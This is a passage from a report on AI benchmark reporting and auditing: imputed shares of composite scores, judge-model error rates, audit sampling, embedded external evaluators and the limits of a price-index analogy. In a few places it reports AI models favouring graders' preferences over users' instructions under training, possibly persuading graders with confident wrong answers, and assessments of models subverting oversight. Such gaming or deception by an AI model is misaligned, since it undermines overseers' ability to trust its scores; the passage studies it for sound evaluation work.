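Developers' own safety reports are more detailed but uneven. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports,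 so developers could improve considerably by copying one another's reporting practices.

### A reporting table for one composite

Suppose an evaluator publishes a composite score of 0.76 for a model. The table shows what the evaluator could publish alongside the score. All the figures are invented except the median error of 4.6 points, which comes from the tests of BenchPress.

| Part | Weight | Source of the value | Score | Observed | Imputed | Evidence about error |
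|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 40% | Executed tests | 0.80 | 40% | 0% | – |
| Written reports | 30% | A judge; people also graded 100 of the 1,000 answers | 0.80 | 3% | 27% | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80 |
| Science questions | 20% | Predicted from other benchmarks | 0.70 | 0% | 20% | Median error of 4.6 points on known scores |
| Week-long projects | 10% | Extrapolated from shorter tasks | 0.60 | 0% | 10% | None |
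| Composite | 100% | | 0.76 | 43% | 57% | |

People graded a tenth of the written reports, so 3 percentage points of the reports' 30% weight count as observed. Adding the 40% from executed tests gives an observed share of 43%, which leaves 57% imputed. The table uses weights because the science benchmark has no graded answers to count.

The observed part averages 0.80. If nothing is known about the rest, its true average could be anything from 0 to 1, so the composite must lie between these limits:

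lowest = 0.43 × 0.80 + 0.57 × 0 = 0.344

highest = 0.43 × 0.80 + 0.57 × 1 = 0.914

The limits are 0.57 apart, which equals the imputed share. The two are always equal for a score that runs from 0 to 1, so the imputed share is the width of the range that remains if the imputed values carry no information. Sampling error in the observed part would widen the range a little.

The evaluator also has to state the target. Executed tests count as observed here only because the target for the coding tasks is the share that pass the tests. If the target were the share of patches that maintainers would accept, the observed share would be 3%, and the limits would be 0.024 and 0.994.

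### Why the share can mislead

Few readers would believe that the imputed values carry no information, so each row of the next table adds one assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | Range for the composite | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 to 0.91 | 0.57 |
| The calibration sample is representative of the written reports | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.33 |
| The predicted science score is within 13 points of the truth | 0.66 to 0.84 | 0.19 |
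| The true score on week-long projects is between 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.13 |

For the written reports, the range uses the 95% margin from PPI++, which is 5.5 points with 100 human grades and 900 others. For the science score, a median error of 4.6 points would put 95% of predictions within about 13 points of the true score if the errors followed a bell curve. The real range may be wider, since BenchPress sometimes makes large errors. The range for week-long projects is a guess, and the evaluator should label it as one.

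The written reports have the largest imputed share, but after these checks they account for only 0.03 of the remaining width. The week-long projects, which have a weight of 10%, account for 0.10 before the last assumption. A more accurate judge would make this contrast greater. If a judge were wrong on only one grade in 100, its errors could move the composite by at most 0.27 points, whereas an extrapolated score 20 points too high would move it by 2 points.

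An evaluator can also use the table to decide what to check next. Running the science benchmark would cut the imputed share to 37% and remove a margin of about 2.6 points from the composite. Having experts grade another 234 written reports would bring the share just below 50% but reduce the composite's margin by only about 0.6 points.

The share is still worth publishing, because each narrower range depends on an assumption that may be false. It is also the one figure a reader can use when the evaluator has measured no errors at all. Suppose a rival model scores 0.74 and every part of its score is observed. The first model leads by 2 points, and the lead disappears if its imputed values are too high on average by

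0.02 / 0.57 = 0.035, or 3.5 points

A reader can compare that figure with typical errors. The judge in the earlier example overestimated the accuracy of a model by 7.5 points when its true accuracy was 50%, so a 3.5-point error is quite possible. If the rival's score also has imputed parts, errors in the same direction may partly cancel.

### Thresholds for flagging or withholding

The price-index rule flags a figure when more than half of its weight is imputed. It would flag this composite and every benchmark that a judge grades in full, whether the judge compares formulas with an answer key or rates essays. A flag on nearly every judge-graded score would soon lose its meaning, so a threshold for AI scores should depend more on the likely error and the claim the score supports than on the imputed share.

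For judge-graded scores, a sensible minimum is for the evaluator to measure the judge's errors on the scored model's own answers. The number of human grades also matters. Arawjo describes the lower limit of 15 grades as only loosely informed by simulations, in which that size made it hardest to control false findings without missing real differences. If a model is right 80% of the time, 15 grades will include about three wrong answers, far too few to estimate specificity. A report that gives error rates should have enough right and wrong calibration answers to support them.

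A claim that one model beats another needs a stricter test than a claim that a model scores above a low threshold. With no assumptions, the composite could be below 0.5. Once the evaluator has checked the judge, the range starts at 0.54, which supports the claim that the model scores above 0.5. No range in the table is narrow enough to support a two-point lead, so an evaluator should report that result as a tie or flag the ranking.

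In safety claims, a low score is often the reassuring one. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to say which results would "rule out" a dangerous capability and whether they set that limit in advance. If the composite measured such a capability and the limit were 0.80, the reported 0.76 would pass. But the range extends to 0.82 even under all the assumptions, so the evaluator could not rule the capability out. Comparing the upper end of the range with the limit would prevent an optimistic estimate from determining whether the model passes.

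Leaving out the weakest parts is not a neutral solution. Without the science questions and week-long projects, the composite would be

(0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.80) / 0.70 = 0.80

This figure is 4 points higher than the published score, because dropping those parts has the same effect as assuming the model would score 0.80 on them. The evaluator could publish both figures. It is better to report a part separately from the main score if it has no observations and no estimate of its error, as with the week-long projects.

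A fixed limit on the imputed share would also add to the pressure to choose tests that a program can grade. The Network warns about this pressure. Replacing the written reports with multiple-choice questions would cut the composite's imputed share from 57% to 30%, but the score would no longer measure the ability to write a report.

### Costs of disclosure

Measuring a judge's errors takes a lot of expert time. In one of STREAM's sample texts, three experts each spend eight minutes grading every answer. At that rate, grading 100 answers takes 40 hours of expert time for each new model. Reporting the imputed share takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already knows which answers a judge graded and which tests nobody ran.

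Paperwork can also discourage evaluators. Reuel and colleagues observe that few people have adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand, so their system extracts most of its information from existing records. Evaluation software could calculate the imputed share from such records too. The risk of automation is that parts of the documentation are then imputed as well. A language model writes some of the benchmark descriptions in their system, although the system checks them for factual consistency.

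Developers have better reasons to keep some other details private. Reed and colleagues suggest that instructions for getting a model's best performance could help attackers or have commercial value, and that publishing test questions could contaminate later training data. They recommend giving full details to an independent third party, which can publicly confirm that the work followed good practice. These concerns barely apply to the reporting table, since weights and error rates reveal no test questions.

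Naming the judge carries some risk, because developers could train their models to get high scores from it. If that training made wrong answers more likely to pass, the judge's specificity on the new model's answers would fall. Fresh human grades for each model would reveal the change.

Evaluators who disclose the imputed share may also look worse than those who don't. A score labelled "57% imputed" seems less reliable than an unlabelled one, even if the unlabelled score comes entirely from an unchecked judge. Developers may feel this disadvantage most strongly. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields and the developers 0.0%. Leaderboards could reduce the disadvantage by asking every evaluator for the imputed share and printing "not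 stated" if they don't provide it.

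## Auditing imputed scores and the limits of the price-index comparison

Readers can't tell from the reporting table whether the judge's specificity is 0.80, or whether a person graded the answers listed as observed. An outside auditor with the underlying records could check both.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor would:

1. trace each value in the score to its source, such as a person, a program, a judge or a prediction;
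2. draw a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including answers it passed and replies it marked as safe;
3. have people grade the sample without seeing those verdicts;
4. recalculate the score with other judges and other imputation rules;
5. run some of the missing tests and compare the results with the predictions;
6. publish any revisions under a rule fixed before the audit began.

Tracing can uncover imputation even in a multiple-choice test that uses no judge. Models sometimes ramble instead of naming an option. The scoring program can then either assign the option closest to the response or record no answer. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) applied both rules to the same answers to 1,670 questions from MMAD, a test about defects in industrial products.

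| Model | Closest option assigned | No answer recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 74.1% | 52.2% |

Under the first rule, the program supplied about a third of the answers for which Pixtral got credit. Llama led by about 8 points under either rule. But if one evaluator scored Pixtral with the first rule and another scored Llama with the second, Pixtral would appear to lead by 13. The choice of rule mattered less on other benchmarks, moving scores by at most 9 points on MMMU and by about 1 on POPE, where nearly every answer named an option.

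The sample has to be random because items that pass can also contain errors. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Reviewing failures helps find tests that reject working code but tends to miss tests that accept bad code. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks, and five engineers read each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, but did not review the 445 unflagged tasks. If one in ten of those is also broken, the true figure would be about 40%.

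By then, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. A model with that pass rate fails about 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that OpenAI's AI-assisted review classified as broken. An auditor who read only the failures would miss those passes, though some of them may be good work.

AI agents can do some of the reading. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used them to inspect 168 benchmarks, far more than a team of engineers could manage. But the agents' findings are imputed until a person confirms them, and agents can miss many problems. In 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, OpenAI's engineers most often blamed tests that checked too little, while the AI-assisted review blamed such tests in only 4.1%.

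*PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal AI agents, shows how to grade blind. Two of its authors scored 48 samples without seeing the judge's score, the model's name or each other's scores. They were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of the samples, but the judge was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. The judge was within 0.5 of their average on 91.7%, which would have looked like good agreement without a measure of how closely people agree. An outside audit should also use graders who did not help build the benchmark.

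### How many answers people have to grade

To estimate a specificity s to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

true negatives, which are harmless replies in a safety test and wrong answers in a capability test. For a specificity of 0.97 and a margin of two points, this is

n = 3.84 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.02² ≈ 280

The formula is slightly optimistic for values this close to 1. If the judge got 97% of 280 true negatives right, a better interval would run from about 0.943 to 0.985.

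People may have to grade many more answers. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the auditor must draw about 1,400 answers to get 280 wrong ones. In a safety test where 1% of replies are harmful, about 283 replies would be enough to estimate specificity, but only about three of them would be harmful, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.90 to within five points takes about 140 harmful replies, which would require a simple random sample of 14,000 replies.

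Sampling flagged replies more heavily reduces the auditor's work, if the auditor weights the results. In the earlier safety example, the judge flagged 387 of 10,000 replies. Suppose the auditor reads 200 of those and 1,000 of the other 9,613. Each flagged reply read then represents about 1.9 replies, and each unflagged one about 9.6. Without these weights, the judge's specificity would appear to be 0.87 instead of 0.97.

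A two-point margin on the judge's specificity is precise enough for most capability tests. If a model is right 70% of the time, an error that size moves the corrected score by roughly 0.6 points. The same margin is too wide for rare behaviour, because the judge's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 4,500 true negatives.

### What checking has changed

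*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K as Stanford's HELM project had graded them. People found about 30 of them invalid. Roughly 28 of those had faults in the grading, which is the step readers are least likely to question. One other problem was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key. These were the first 100 problems in the set, not a random sample, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

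A judge model can also score answers wrongly when it is given the correct answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI models' attempts at a Polish legal examination, using the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave every attempt a higher score than the human examining committee did. GPT-4o and the committee broadly agreed about style, but GPT-4o overlooked many legal and logical weaknesses that the committee had marked down. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do better.

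Some grades hold up when people check them. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a system for analysing brain images, reports that people checked a random 20% of its judges' verdicts and confirmed 261 of 272. The other 11 differed by one step in severity. No verdict was reversed, which puts the 95% upper bound on the reversal rate at about 1.1%. However, the people checked each item against the judge's recorded verdict, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

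Re-grading with a second judge takes fewer resources but reveals less. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to re-grade 207 of the 1,850 runs that GPT-5.2 had graded. The new scores were 0.16 points higher on average, on a scale with a maximum of 4, and the top two systems stayed the same. But both judges used the same first-stage analysis of the agents' code, so any mistake in it affected both sets of grades. An independent audit has to replace the whole grading process, including the first stage.

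The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of judge. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An auditor should publish the whole range, as BLS did when it recalculated October 2025's housing indexes with other methods.

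Running 100 randomly chosen missing tests would check the predicted results fairly precisely. If the errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 4.6 points, their average has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. If selective reporting had made the predictions three points too high on average, the audit would detect it. When a developer has withdrawn a model, the auditor should list the test as impossible to run rather than substitute an easier one.

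The last step guards against correcting only the convenient errors. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI keeps dated notes of changes to how it runs the test. A rule would add a commitment to act, such as publishing a correction whenever the audited score falls outside the original interval, in either direction. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after its audit, but no rule required it to.

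### What outside auditors can see

Anyone who can pay for access to a released model can run missing tests, and anyone with the model's published answers can recalculate its score. The first three steps are harder, because the developer usually holds the transcripts and verdicts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that most outside evaluators have tested models only through an external interface. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that they typically get little time or technical information.

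Evaluators have gained wider access this year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Some evaluators now work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will do so: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research has published its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

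| Assessment | Length | What the outsiders examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 3 weeks | Some of the systems that monitor AI agents | One person |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 6 days | The Hugging Face hacking incident | Could not query the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
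| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or oversight | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to staff not approved in advance |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | 6 weeks | Internal alignment tests and past transcripts | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

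An auditor checking a score needs a full list of transcripts more than access to Slack. Transluce's terms come closest to what an audit needs, because its staff can read a large number of transcripts from earlier tests. But OpenAI chooses which tests they see and decides on any request for more, so even a random draw from those transcripts would not be a random sample of OpenAI's results. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

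Outsiders with deep access can reach a different conclusion from the developer's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The law is beginning to require outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so an auditor could probably do it without re-grading any answers.

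### Where the comparison with price indexes fails

A missing price was usually a fact that somebody could have recorded in the shop, but whether a reply is harmful may be only a matter of judgment, which no later check can settle. Defining the target as the decision of named experts, as suggested earlier for code review, avoids much of this problem. Price indexes also include values that nobody can observe directly, such as homeowners' imputed rent, and some AI labels depend less on judgment than others. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, two people who checked how to score MMAD answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, close to full agreement. Few panels would agree that well about harmful advice. Evaluators can therefore adopt statistical offices' practice of publishing the imputed share, but they also have to publish the experts' instructions and rate of agreement. The price on the shelf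 in November corrects a bad guess, whereas a second panel's grades may differ from the first panel's without correcting them.

Weights are a bigger problem for composites. BLS takes its weights from surveys of household spending, but AI evaluators have no equivalent, and the imputed share changes with the weights they pick. In the reporting example, weighting the four parts equally would lower the score from 0.76 to 0.725 and raise the imputed share from 57% to 72.5%, without any change in the grading. A user can supply better weights than the evaluator; for example, a law firm could weight each kind of task by the hours its staff spend on it. This is a good reason to publish the imputed share and likely error of every part, so that users can recalculate both for the composite. Because the result depends on the choice of weights, a single imputed share is much less informative for a composite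 than for a price index.

Developers can use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training, whereas shops gain nothing by setting prices to suit an imputation rule. Apollo Research cites its joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions as this kind of training continues. If training lowers a judge's specificity from 0.80 to 0.70 for a model whose true accuracy stays at 70%, the model's score rises from 72.5% to 75.5%.

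One of the main lessons from the Bureau of Labor Statistics is to fix the imputation rule in advance, which protected the agency from the charge that it had picked a convenient method. But AI developers can train a model to score well with a judge they know in advance. To keep the protection without creating this problem, evaluators could announce how they will randomly choose the judge and the human-graded sample, then draw both after the developer has finished training. A model can still learn to persuade people with confident wrong answers, so the graders need time to check facts.

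The last difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the results, because they sell the models they grade, while BLS does not sell the goods it prices. Statistical offices also face pressure, since a low inflation figure saves a government money on pensions and bonds that rise with the index. They have protected themselves with written rules and published methods, and developers could adopt both. Grading one's own work does not always produce flattering results, as the strict judges in the brain-imaging check show. But BLS cannot decide which shops a critic may visit to check prices, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

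Developers therefore need graders with nothing to gain, as well as written rules. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that a developer owns or whose pay depends on their findings. It also gives evaluators full editorial control and limits what a developer may redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Neither document covers how to sample grades. An auditor who re-grades a developer's scores should also draw the sample from a complete list of the results, because a developer that picks the transcripts can make a poor judge look accurate without changing any grades.
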